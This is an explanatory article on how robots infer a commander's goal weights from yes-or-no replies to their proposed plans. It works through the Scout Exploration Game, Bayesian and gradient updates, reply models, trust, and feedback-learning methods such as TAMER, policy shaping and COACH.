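# How robot teams infer a commander's priorities from accept or reject replies

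## The setting: one commander, several robots and a reply of yes or no

Preference inference is the problem of working out from a person's actions how much they value each of several competing goals. Roboticists study it because people's priorities are rarely in a form that a machine can plan with. In a restricted version of the problem, one person, the commander, directs several robots only by replying to their plans. Before acting, each robot sends the commander a plan, called a proposal, and the commander answers only "accept" or "reject". The robots must estimate from a few dozen replies which goals matter most to the commander, then act on that estimate without further instruction.

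*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes the Scout Exploration Game, a browser game built around this arrangement. University students played the commander, and three simulated scouts crossed an unknown map. The game is a good running example because the experimenters wrote the commander's priorities themselves and could compare the scouts' estimate with them, which isn't possible with a real commander.

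### Why the reply is so short

Attention is a commander's scarcest resource when directing many machines. Armed forces currently deal with this by assigning more people. Breaking Defense (2026) describes a model in which each drone needs at least one trained operator, who directs it constantly by remote control during all but the most basic tasks. Col. Nicholas Ryan, who directs the US Army's transformation of uncrewed aircraft, told Military Times, in *US Army lets soldiers flaunt their drone skills in first-ever competition* (2026), that the Army wants one operator to control many drones simultaneously, and added: "It's not there just yet."

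The US military is funding work on this gap. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, announced a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's intent into machine execution across a whole fleet (DIU, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators tested each entry live and assessed whether it reduced the operator's workload. The department plans to publish results only when the competition ends, so there is no public evidence yet on how well the entries work.

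Military robots communicate over radio links with little bandwidth, delays and intermittent signals, and an opponent may be jamming them on purpose. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, point out that any system relying on a continuous, high-bandwidth connection is vulnerable to such interference. A yes or no reply needs only one bit. In the Scout Exploration Game, each round has three proposals, so the replies take three bits, and the students played between 15 and 17 rounds on average. The scouts therefore learned everything they knew about a commander's priorities from about 50 bits, roughly the size of a six-letter word in ordinary text encoding.

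Commanders can also state their priorities in words. For DIU's challenge, Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, then head of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted commanders to use plain language to express effects, constraints, timing and priorities. Speech conveys more than a yes or no when the connection and the time available allow it, but it tends to leave out the number that a planner needs. "Put concealment before speed" doesn't tell a robot how many extra minutes a stretch of tree cover is worth. Replies to concrete plans provide evidence about that number, because every plan already trades one goal against another. Yuan and colleagues give a related reason for their set-up, which is that human needs are too varied to code into a robot beforehand, and that people and machines represent values differently enough to make a direct transfer hard. The game is more restrictive than most real deployments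 would be because it removes speech entirely, but that makes it a clean test of how much robots can learn from the replies alone.

### Intent, and who chooses the method

Soldiers have dealt with a version of this problem for two centuries, with human subordinates. The US Army's *ADRP 6-0* (2012) distinguishes detailed command from mission command and traces the latter to the German *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission-type tactics". That tradition required officers to do what they judged the situation required, and its central idea was that they should understand the broader purpose of a task. The US Army's main doctrine publication of the same period defined mission command as a way of exercising authority that enables "disciplined initiative within the commander’s intent".

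Commander's intent is the outcome a commander wants and the reasons for wanting it. The subordinate largely chooses the method. Doctrines differ slightly on this. The Australian definition that Hepworth and colleagues use lists purpose, method and end state, although the same doctrine sums up mission orders as "what not how". The commander's reasons matter because situations change after the order is given, and a subordinate who knows only the order has nothing to guide them once it stops making sense.

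People are not especially good at working out what a commander wants. In an experiment that Shattuck and Woods reported in 2000, company commanders received a battalion order that included the battalion commander's intent, and then the situation changed. Their actions matched that intent in only 34% of cases. These were trained officers with a written statement of the intent, so it is unreasonable to expect a robot to infer a commander's priorities perfectly from 50 bits of yes-or-no replies.

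Hepworth and colleagues propose extending mission command to machines. Debates on autonomous weapons have long centred on "meaningful human control", which they define as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. They want to replace it with "meaningful human command", where the machine acts on its own within the bounds of the commander's intent. They illustrate this with a fictional story in which an uncrewed ground vehicle has to carry a wounded soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers the commander three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one off the road, and a well-hidden one that is steep and slow. The commander chooses the second, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks for a report if any deviation adds more than 5% to the travel time. On the way, a fallen tree forces a detour that would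 add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

When the vehicle reaches the fallen tree, it has to decide what to do without being able to ask anyone. A record of the commander's earlier decision ("route two") no longer helps, but an estimate of how the commander trades time against exposure still does. The story illustrates this well, but it is weak evidence that machines can work this way. In 2020, Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether the principle of commander's intent applies to machines. Hepworth and colleagues change this to "yes", but they base their answer on a vignette they wrote, in which the vehicle correctly infers what its commander wants. They acknowledge that in practice the intent would have to be in a form that a machine can act on. Numerical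 priorities are a partial candidate, since they cover the trade-offs between goals but leave out the purpose behind those goals and the hard limits around them.

### Approval beforehand and command by negation

A commander who lets subordinates choose their methods can still check those choices in two common ways. One is approval, where the subordinate submits a plan and waits for permission. The other is command by negation, where the subordinate announces a plan and carries it out unless the superior refuses. The US Navy developed command by negation in the 1980s, when better sensors and communications threatened to give the officer in charge of a task force more information than one person could handle. A ship's captain reports an intended action with the tag UNODIR, "unless otherwise directed", and goes ahead without waiting for a reply.

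If the link drops, a robot that needs approval stands still, while a robot under command by negation carries out its plan, even if a refusal was on its way. The steady stream of reports under command by negation also tempts senior officers to meddle with individual units, which undoes the benefit of the arrangement.

The two arrangements also differ as sources of evidence. Under approval, every proposal gets an explicit answer, and both acceptance and refusal are informative. Under negation, a refusal is clear, but silence could mean that the superior agreed, never read the message, or sent an objection that got lost. The busier the superior, the less a robot can conclude from silence. Approval is therefore better for inferring priorities, but it requires somebody to answer every time.

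### The rules of the Scout Exploration Game

The game uses approval, with a variation at the end of each turn. The map is a 20-by-20 board of tiles, with a base in the bottom right corner and a destination in the upper left. Tiles may hold various devices, and each tile stays hidden until a scout comes close enough to observe it. The team has to find a safe path from the base to the destination. The commander sees only what the scouts report and cannot move anything.

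On the way, the scouts can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices (loops of devices joined by wires, which may be bombs), exploring tiles, and collecting resources (gold bricks). These goals conflict, since picking up each brick off the direct path takes extra time.

The commander's priorities are four percentages that add up to 100 and set how much each goal counts. The experimenters randomly assigned each student one of seven sets of priorities and showed it only to that student. Four of the sets have a single dominant goal, two have two equally important goals, and one gives weight to every goal except resources. The scouts' initial estimate is 25% for each goal.

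When the scouts need guidance, each of the three proposes one movement plan, and the commander accepts or rejects each plan separately. The scouts then revise their estimate of the commander's priorities. A scout whose plan was accepted follows it as far as it can, though a newly discovered obstacle may interrupt it. A scout whose plan was rejected computes a new one from the revised estimate and follows it without asking again. Between rounds, the scouts act on their latest estimate and make no proposals.

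Yuan and colleagues barred a rejected scout from submitting another plan in the same turn, to keep the exchange from becoming teleoperation. If a scout could keep submitting plans until the commander accepted one, it would do well even with no idea of the priorities, because the commander would be steering it by elimination. A high score would then be no evidence that the scouts had learned anything. With one round per turn, a rejected scout's next move depends on what it inferred from the rejection, so an error in its estimate of the priorities affects what happens on the map.

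Under this rule, the replacement plan runs without anyone's approval, so a scout that misreads a refusal may swap a mediocre plan for a worse one. This does little harm in the game, because the scouts are unlikely to make catastrophic mistakes and are guaranteed to reach the far corner eventually. It would matter a lot for a vehicle carrying a casualty, which should have a safeguard beyond the estimated priorities. One option is a fixed limit that triggers a report, like the 5% rule in the story by Hepworth and colleagues.

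Having the scouts plan the routes saves the commander work. Yuan and colleagues estimate that there are about 10^126 possible courses of play on the scouts' side, compared with the 10^123 they give for chess. On the commander's side there are about 10^16, with eight possible combinations of replies in each of about 18 rounds. These counts are a poor guide to difficulty, but they give some idea of how much work the commander is spared.

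### From priorities to a plan

A robot can use priorities only if it can score plans with them. The game does this in two steps. The scouts first describe each plan by its features: four numbers, one per goal, for how far the plan is expected to serve that goal by the end of the game. They then multiply each feature by the weight of its goal and add up the results:

score = (weight of time × time feature) + (weight of devices × devices feature) + (weight of exploring × exploring feature) + (weight of resources × resources feature)

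The weights are the commander's percentages written as fractions, so they sum to 1. A goal outside the list of four cannot affect the score, however much the commander cares about it.

In a small example with invented numbers, a single scout has two plans. It can head straight for the destination or detour past a half-explored circuit.

| Plan | Saving time | Devices | Exploring | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
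| Direct route | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Detour | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If the commander puts time first, with a weight of 0.7 on time and 0.1 on each of the other goals, the direct route scores 0.63 + 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.69 and the detour scores 0.37. If the commander instead puts devices first, with 0.7 on devices and 0.1 on each of the other goals, the direct route drops to 0.21 and the detour rises to 0.73. The ranking changes only because of the weights, since the features of each route stay the same.

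The scouts have to estimate the features because most of the map is hidden. The wire that the scout has spotted may close into a loop around a bomb, or it may lead nowhere. The scouts make their estimates by forward simulation. They keep a belief about the map, meaning a probability for each way the hidden tiles might turn out. They sample a complete map from that belief, simulate the plan on it to the end of the game, and record how far the plan served each goal. They repeat this over many sampled maps and average the results. The 0.9 for devices in the table would be such an average.

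The scouts are unsure about the weights as well, and here the weighted sum pays off. Suppose the scout considers the two commanders above equally likely. One way to score the direct route is to work it out for each commander and average: half of 0.69 plus half of 0.21 makes 0.45. The other way is to average the weights first, which gives 0.4 for time, 0.4 for devices and 0.1 for each of the others, and then compute one score. The result is again 0.45. For the detour both methods give 0.55. This is no accident of the numbers. In a weighted sum every weight enters only by multiplication with a feature, so the average of the scores always equals the score of the averages. Writing w for the weights, s for the true state of the map and f(plan, s) for the features, the first equation of the 2022 paper rests on this step:

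expected value of [w · f(plan, s)] = (average w) · (average f(plan, s))

where the dot stands for "multiply goal by goal and add up". The scouts choose the plan for which the right-hand side is largest. They never have to carry a probability for every conceivable set of weights through the planning. Four averages are enough.

The step is valid only under two conditions. First, the score must be linear in the weights, as a weighted sum is. If the commander's satisfaction depended on the square of a weight, two beliefs with the same average could lead to different best plans. Yuan and colleagues say that their formula would need replacing for nonlinear values. Second, the weights and the hidden map must be independent of each other. This holds in the game because the experimenters assigned priorities at random. It is less likely to hold outside a laboratory, where a commander who puts bombs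 first often does so because there are bombs in the area. The priorities then carry information about the map that the formula leaves out.

Averages also hide how uncertain a scout's estimate is. A scout that puts all its probability on weights of 0.4 for time and 0.4 for devices will pick the same plan as a scout that splits its probability between the two commanders in the example, although the second scout would gain far more from asking a question.

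In the real game, the planner works on all three scouts together, and there are far too many joint plans to check them all. The paper gives the number as (20 × 20)^K for K scouts, or 64 million for three. The scouts therefore use rules of thumb to build a shorter list and choose the best plan on it, so "optimal" means the best of the plans they checked. Each scout then makes only the first move of its plan before the team plans again using what it has just seen.

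### What a reply changes

The last step is to turn a reply into new weights using Bayes' rule, also known as probability updating. The rule starts with a probability for each candidate explanation, multiplies it by how likely the event was under that explanation, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Explanations that made the event likely gain probability, and the others lose it.

The scout in the example starts with a probability of 0.5 that the commander puts devices first and 0.5 that the commander puts time first. It proposes the detour, which has the higher expected score. Suppose a commander who puts devices first would accept this plan nine times out of ten, and one who puts time first would accept it two times out of ten, perhaps through inattention. If the reply is "accept", the scout multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance of acceptance, which gives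 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for devices and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for time. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives the new probability that devices come first, 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82.

If the reply is "reject", the products are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for devices first and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for time first, so the probability of devices first falls to about 0.11. The average weights become roughly 0.63 for time and 0.17 for devices. With these weights, the direct route scores 0.64 and the detour 0.41, so the scout turns towards the destination without asking again.

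The scouts of Yuan and colleagues keep one running estimate of the four weights and adjust it after each round, which is simpler than keeping a list of candidate commanders, as in the example. Both methods depend on figures like the 0.9 and the 0.2 assumed in the example. To get such figures, a robot needs a reply model, a formula for how likely a commander with given priorities is to accept a given plan.

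## Turning one yes or no into evidence about priorities

A commander who accepts a plan has judged it better than something else, but a robot can't tell from the reply what that was. The commander may compare each plan with a private minimum standard or with what the scouts would do otherwise. A robot has to assume one or the other before it can calculate how likely an "accept" was, and the assumption changes what it learns from the reply.

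The scout in the running example could go straight to the destination or detour past a half-explored circuit. Suppose it now proposes a shorter detour that covers only part of the circuit.

| Plan | Saving time | Devices | Exploring | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Short detour | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Full detour | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A commander who puts time first (0.7 on time, 0.1 on each of the other goals) gives the short detour a score of 0.47, and one who puts devices first gives it 0.59. If both accept any plan that scores above 0.4, they will both accept the detour, and the scout learns nothing about which of them it is working for. If they compare the detour with the direct route instead, they disagree. The time-first commander gives the direct route 0.69, which is 0.22 higher than the detour. The devices-first commander gives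 it 0.21, which is 0.38 lower.

### Replies as choices

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give a general method for this kind of problem. They treat many of the things people do around robots as choices from a set of options, and assume that people tend to pick options that lead to better robot behaviour. The designer must specify the options the person chose between and what each would have made the robot do. Jeon and colleagues call this second step grounding, and it is necessary because a robot can score a route but not a word or a button press.

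Sometimes the options are known, as when a person picks one of two routes on a screen. Otherwise the designer has to guess them. Jeon and colleagues assume that a person who switches a robot off could have left it alone, so they compare the route the robot was following with one on which it stops and stays put. For punishment, they compare what the robot did with what the person expected it to do, because experiments have found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. They warn that guessing the options wrong can worsen the estimate of what the person wants.

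If the commander accepts, the robot carries out the proposed plan. The result of a rejection depends on the rules. If a rejected robot has to stand still, the commander is choosing between the plan and no action. In the Scout Exploration Game, a rejected scout immediately starts a new plan, so a commander who knows the rules has no reason to compare the proposal with standing still.

The same method works when the commander judges plans against a fixed standard. Because the weights sum to 1, an imaginary plan with a feature value of 0.5 for every goal scores 0.5 whatever the commander's priorities are. Judging a plan against a standard of 0.5 is therefore the same as comparing it with that imaginary plan.

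### A formula for the reply

Commanders aren't perfectly consistent, so the recipe works with probabilities. The chance that a person picks an option grows exponentially with its score. With only two options, this becomes

probability of "accept" = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (w · d)))

where w stands for the weights, d for the features of the proposal minus the features of the alternative, and exp for the exponential function. The product w · d is how much better the proposal is by the commander's own priorities. Beta (β), the consistency parameter, sets how strongly this advantage affects the reply. At β = 0 the commander answers at random. At β = 5, the commander accepts a plan that is better by 0.2 about 73% of the time.

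Psychologists and economists have used this formula for decades, often under the name Boltzmann rationality. Jeon and colleagues justify it as the formula that adds the fewest assumptions when a designer knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. This makes it a sensible place to start, but it isn't evidence that commanders answer this way.

For the short detour against the direct route, d is (−0.4, +0.6, 0, 0). The two plans do equally well on exploring and resources, so the reply gives no direct evidence about those priorities. Jeon and colleagues show the same effect with a robot that can walk around a rug or across it. Both routes end at the goal, so the person's choice between them is evidence about the rug but not about the goal.

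A perfectly consistent commander would accept the short detour only if 0.6 times the devices weight is at least 0.4 times the time weight, which means that devices matter at least two thirds as much as time. A no would mean that they matter less than that. With a finite β, the reply only makes one of these two cases more probable than the other.

### Updating on one reply

With β = 5, the time-first commander accepts the short detour with probability 0.25 and the devices-first commander with probability 0.87. (For the full detour against the direct route the formula gives 0.17 and 0.93, close to the 0.2 and 0.9 that the earlier example simply assumed.) If the scout starts with a probability of 0.5 for each commander, Bayes' rule after an "accept" gives

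probability of devices first = (0.5 × 0.87) / (0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 0.78

A devices-first commander would reject with probability 0.13, and a commander with the other priority would reject with probability 0.75, so a "reject" lowers the probability of devices first to 0.15. A "reject" is stronger evidence than an "accept" here because a devices-first commander would rarely send one.

These numbers hold only if the commander compared the proposal with the direct route. The table below keeps the proposal, the priorities and β the same and changes only the comparison. In its last row, each commander compares the proposal with the plan they like best, which is the direct route for the time-first commander and the full detour for the devices-first one.

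| The commander compares the short detour with | Chance of yes, time first | Chance of yes, devices first | Devices first after a yes | Devices first after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a fixed standard of 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| the direct route | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| their own favourite plan | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

The last row is the most worrying. A devices-first commander who expected the full detour will probably refuse the short one because it doesn't go far enough. A scout that assumes the commander was comparing the short detour with the direct route will conclude that the commander cares little about devices, and will head away from the circuit even though the commander wanted more of it.

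Comparing a plan with the wrong baseline can even reverse the direction of the update. For example, a very short detour with features (0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) scores 0.3 lower on time and 0.4 higher on devices than the direct route, so a yes raises the probability of devices first to 0.72. Against a fixed standard of 0.5, the same detour does slightly better on time than on devices, so a yes lowers that probability to 0.46.

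How far one reply shifts the estimate also depends on β. At β = 1, a yes to the short detour against the direct route raises the probability of devices first only to 0.57. At β = 20, it raises it to 0.99, and a single no drops it to about 1 in 2,000. A scout that assumes such a consistent commander would need several contrary replies to recover from one mistaken click.

### What the scouts compare a proposal with

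To model the commander's reply to one scout's proposal, Yuan and colleagues divide the planner's shortlist of joint plans into those that include the proposal and those that leave it out. In their model, the commander tends to accept the proposal when including it serves the commander's priorities better than leaving it out.

As printed, their formula adds up the features of the plans in each group instead of averaging them. *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration* (Gao, 2022), the doctoral thesis of one of the paper's co-authors, has the same sums. The difference matters when the groups are unequal in size. Suppose two joint plans include the proposal and score 0.6 each, while eight leave it out and score 0.4 each. If the model compares averages, the proposal is ahead by 0.2 and the chance of a yes at β = 5 is 0.73. If it compares sums, the proposal's total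 is 1.2 against 3.2, and the chance of a yes falls to about 1 in 22,000, only because more plans leave the proposal out.

If the groups are the same size, a sum is the average multiplied by a constant, which β can absorb. Yuan and colleagues leave the details of how they construct the list to their supplement, so readers can't tell from the main paper whether the groups are equal. They explain that a proposal does well when including it is more beneficial than excluding it, which makes much better sense for averages than for sums. Averaging is therefore the safest choice for anyone reusing the formula.

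The average alternative is an odd standard for a commander to use, because the average includes mediocre plans that the scouts would never carry out. This makes it a lower bar than the best alternative. If commanders compare each proposal with the best alternative instead, they will refuse more often than the formula predicts, and the scouts will infer too much from those refusals.

### The scouts' shortcut

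Bayes' rule is easy to apply with two candidate commanders, but with four weights that can take any values summing to 1, a robot would need to keep a probability for a large number of combinations. The scouts instead keep a single estimate of the weights and, after each reply, adjust it slightly in the direction that makes that reply more probable.

To find that direction, take the logarithm of the probability of the reply and ask how fast it changes as each weight changes. For the formula above, the answer is short:

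change in weights = step size × β × (reply − predicted probability of "accept") × d

Let f be the proposal's features, g the alternative's features and p the predicted probability of a yes. Yuan and colleagues write the rule as the features the commander picked minus the features the model predicted on average, which are p × f + (1 − p) × g. After a yes, the commander has picked f, so the difference is (1 − p) × (f − g). After a no, the commander has picked g, so the difference is −p × (f − g). Both results equal (reply − p) × (f − g), where the reply is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject".

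At the scouts' starting weights of 0.25 each, the short detour scores 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.05 higher than the direct route, and β = 5 gives a predicted probability of 0.56 that the commander says yes. If the commander does say yes, the surprise is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44. With a step size of 0.1, the time weight changes by 0.1 × 5 × 0.44 × (−0.4), or about −0.09, and the devices weight by about +0.13. The weights now sum to 1.04, so the scout subtracts an equal share of the excess from each weight, which gives the nearest set of weights that sums to 1.

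| | Time | Devices | Exploring | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After a yes | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| After a no | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

A no changes the weight on devices more than a yes does, because the scout already considered a yes more likely. If the scout had been certain of the answer, the reply would not have changed any weights. The weights on exploring and resources shift slightly, but only because of the final correction, since neither plan had an advantage on those goals.

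The shortcut loses two properties of Bayes' rule. The first is that the order of the replies doesn't matter. Suppose the commander accepts a proposal once and rejects it once. With Bayes' rule, the two-commander scout ends up at 0.38 for devices first in either order. With the shortcut, the devices weight ends up at 0.18 if the yes comes first and 0.26 if the no comes first. The shortcut gives the most recent reply more influence, which would help if the commander's priorities changed during the mission. In the game they stay fixed, so the extra influence only adds noise.

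The scout also keeps no record of how much evidence it has collected. With a constant step size, a surprising reply in the fifteenth round moves the estimate as far as an equally surprising one in the first, even if all the replies in between were consistent. A Bayesian scout would change its estimate less in the fifteenth round.

### What the replies cannot separate

Weights and consistency enter the formula only as a product, so different commanders can give identical replies. For example, a devices-first commander may have β = 5, while another answers more consistently, with β = 10, but has weights of 0.05 on time, 0.35 on devices and 0.3 on each of the other two goals. For the short detour against the direct route, β × (w · d) is 1.9 for both. They are equally likely to accept any plan that trades only time against devices, so the robots can't tell them apart however many such plans they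 propose.

But the two commanders want quite different missions. If a scout offers to give up 0.2 on time for a gain of 0.4 on resources, the first commander is nearly indifferent and accepts with probability 0.52, while the second accepts with probability 0.75. A robot that only asked about time and devices would miss this difference, and might walk past gold that the commander wanted.

Requiring the weights to sum to 1 fixes the problem in principle, but only if the proposals vary all four goals independently and are not all even trades, in which the gains and losses across the four goals add up to zero. With even trades only, a robot can make the weights more equal, raise β to compensate, and predict exactly the same replies. Yuan and colleagues avoid estimating β by using one reply model for every student. They suggest replacing it with a model fitted to each person, using data pooled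 from several games.

The weights also depend on the units of the features. If the game's designers doubled every value of the devices feature, a commander with the same wishes would need a smaller weight on devices. A weight of 0.7 therefore describes the commander's priorities only if we also know the scale the robots use to count devices.

A commander can also accept a plan without weighing it, because the robots have been right so far. A robot that sees only the replies has little to distinguish this from approval of the plan's trade-offs, and the problem gets worse as the commander comes to trust the robots more.

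### Learning from people who follow or ignore advice

A series of experiments at the University of Michigan focused on trust. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) asked students to search 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, a drone reported how likely a threat was, and a software adviser recommended either using an armoured robot for protection or going in without it. The robot took about 15 seconds to deploy, and meeting a gunman without it reduced health by 5 points. The student made the final decision.

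The only two goals are saving health and saving time, so the adviser has to learn just one number, the weight on health. The reference point is also clear because there are only two actions, so a student who ignores the recommendation is choosing the other one.

Trust enters through the reply model. Bhat and colleagues assume that a person follows the recommendation outright with a probability equal to their current trust, t, and otherwise decides between the two actions on their merits. If q is the probability that the person would pick the recommended action on its merits, then

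probability of following = t + (1 − t) × q

probability of ignoring = (1 − t) × (1 − q)

The adviser applies Bayes' rule to these probabilities after every decision. It also raises its estimate of trust when a recommendation turns out at least as well for the person as the other action would have, and lowers it otherwise.

This model makes a yes weaker evidence than a no. In the running example, q is 0.25 for the time-first commander and 0.87 for the devices-first one. If trust is 0.6, the chances of a yes become 0.70 and 0.95, and a yes raises the probability of devices-first from 0.5 to only 0.58, compared with 0.78 in the model without trust. A no lowers it to 0.15 in both models. Trust makes a no rarer, but it multiplies the chance of a no by the same factor, (1 − t), for both commanders, so the factor cancels and a no remains just as informative.

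The experiments compared three advisers. The first did no learning and assumed that the student shared its fixed weights. The second learned the student's weights and used them to predict the student's behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own. The third learned the student's weights and adopted them. Each student completed one mission with each adviser, in a balanced order. In the first study, with 12 engineering students, the third adviser earned the most trust and agreement. The study's conclusion also mentions better performance, but the results cover only trust and agreement.

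*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger test with 54 students. In one experiment, the learning started from an informed belief, which the researchers had computed from data on earlier players of a similar game. In the other, it started from a uniform belief, which treated every possible weight on health as equally likely. The performance score combines remaining health and remaining time, using the weights each student stated before the mission.

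| | No learning | Learns, keeps its own weights | Learns and adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed start (30 students)** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uniform start (24 students)** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
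| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With a uniform start, adopting the student's weights clearly raised trust and agreement, and students reported a lower workload. With an informed start, it made no difference to trust or agreement, and students said they were less willing to rely on the adaptive adviser than on the one that never learned. Bhat and colleagues suspect that even small adjustments made the adaptive adviser seem less predictable. None of the differences in performance was statistically significant.

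The adaptive adviser's advantage seems to have come mostly from how poor the other advisers were. Between the two experiments, trust in the adviser that never learned fell from 0.73 to 0.42, while trust in the adaptive one fell only from 0.72 to 0.65. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different students. In the 12-person study, the uniform belief also set the fixed weights of the advisers that did not adapt. If the larger experiment did the same, those advisers weighted health and time equally while advising students who mostly cared more about health. Learning helped by correcting a poor starting point, so it added little when the starting point was already good.

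The lack of an effect on performance does not rule out a benefit for robot teams. The students could see the threat level and the search times, and they overruled bad advice, whereas the commander in the Scout Exploration Game cannot overrule a refused scout's next plan. With 24 people and widely varying scores, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement.

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) is the direct follow-up. It reports human results from the same 24 students and adds a simulation. Simulated people kept trusting an adviser whose weights differed from theirs when the chance of a threat at each site was low, but lost trust in it when the chance was high. An adaptive adviser kept their trust in both conditions. The simulated people made their decisions using the same reply model that the adviser used to interpret them,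 so the simulation shows that the learning works when the model is right, but not how well the model fits real people.

In the simulation, trust stayed generally low when the person and the adviser were both extremely averse to risk, even though their weights matched. The adviser chose what was best on average, but the simulated person judged each choice by its outcome. Nothing happened at most low-threat sites, so precautions there looked like wasted time. A real commander who thinks this way may refuse a plan because a similar one turned out badly last time. Robots that use the formula above, or any similar reply model, would attribute that refusal to the commander's priorities.

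## Other ways to learn from approval and refusal

A robot can learn from a yes or no without inferring any priorities, by learning which actions win approval and doing more of them. Most early research on teaching robots by approval worked this way. These methods need no list of goals or weighted sum. The methods differ in how the robot interprets a yes, which affects how many replies it needs and whether it can use what it has learned on a new map.

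### Approval as something to predict

In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches a robot and gives positive or negative feedback as it acts. The robot uses this feedback to fit a function that predicts how much approval an action would get in a given situation. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

The robot considers only the action being judged. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) justifies this on the grounds that the person's feedback already accounts for the action's long-term consequences. Someone who praises a left turn, for example, has usually thought about where it leads.

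A TAMER scout in the Scout Exploration Game would predict how likely the commander is to accept each plan, then follow the one most likely to be accepted. This works poorly if the commander accepts anything that is good enough. Suppose the time-first commander from the running example accepts every plan that scores above 0.4. The direct route scores 0.69 and the short detour 0.47, so the scout learns that both are certain to be accepted. It then has no basis for choosing the direct route, even though the commander likes it much better.

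The function's inputs determine whether its predictions carry over to a new map. Approval for "go left on tile 57" is no use on a different map. If the inputs are the four features of a plan, the function works wherever the scout can calculate those features, and TAMER then comes close to the scouts' own weight update. *Deep TAMER* (2017) uses a neural network as the function, and in only a few minutes its human trainers produced agents that played a video game better than those trained by standard deep reinforcement learning.

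### Approval as a label

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat approval as a label saying that the action was right for the situation. The robot keeps a tally for every combination of situation and action. If C is the probability that a label is correct and Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of refusals, then

probability that the action is right = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

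This is Bayes' rule with a starting probability of 0.5. If labels are right 80% of the time and an action has two more approvals than refusals, the formula gives a probability of 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. A lead of one gives 0.80, and a lead of three gives 0.98.

The result depends only on the difference between the number of approvals and refusals, so 12 approvals and 10 refusals also give 0.94. Such a mixed record should make a robot doubt that the labels are right 80% of the time, but C is fixed in the formula.

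Griffith and colleagues designed the method to work alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error from a reward that a programmer has defined. They report that it worked well with infrequent and inconsistent feedback in tests on the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) write in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* that policy shaping has generally done better than adding the person's feedback to the programmed reward, because it leaves that reward untouched. Griffith and colleagues also say the method doesn't convert feedback into rewards or values. One of the paper's reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, found the work sound overall but disputed this claim, arguing that counting the labels essentially turns them into values.

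If labels are right 80% of the time, a robot needs a little over three of them, on average, before approvals of a correct action outnumber refusals by two. At that rate, the 50 or so replies in a Scout Exploration Game would settle about 15 decisions, on a board with 400 tiles. The scouts also rarely face the same decision twice, because the map changes as they uncover it. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, replaces the tally with a neural network that applies each label to similar situations as well. In simulation, the network matched or beat the alternatives on average.

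### Approval as a comparison with current behaviour

TAMER and policy shaping both assume that a person's opinion of an action doesn't depend on how the robot has been behaving. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this by hiring people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed it behaving that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoids the green tiles but isn't the shortest, and the trainers rated its first step from −50 to 50.

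| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised a step when it followed bad behaviour but criticised the same step when it followed better behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model feedback as an advantage, meaning the value of an action minus the average value of what the robot currently does in that situation. Their algorithm, COACH, stores only the robot's current behaviour and makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback.

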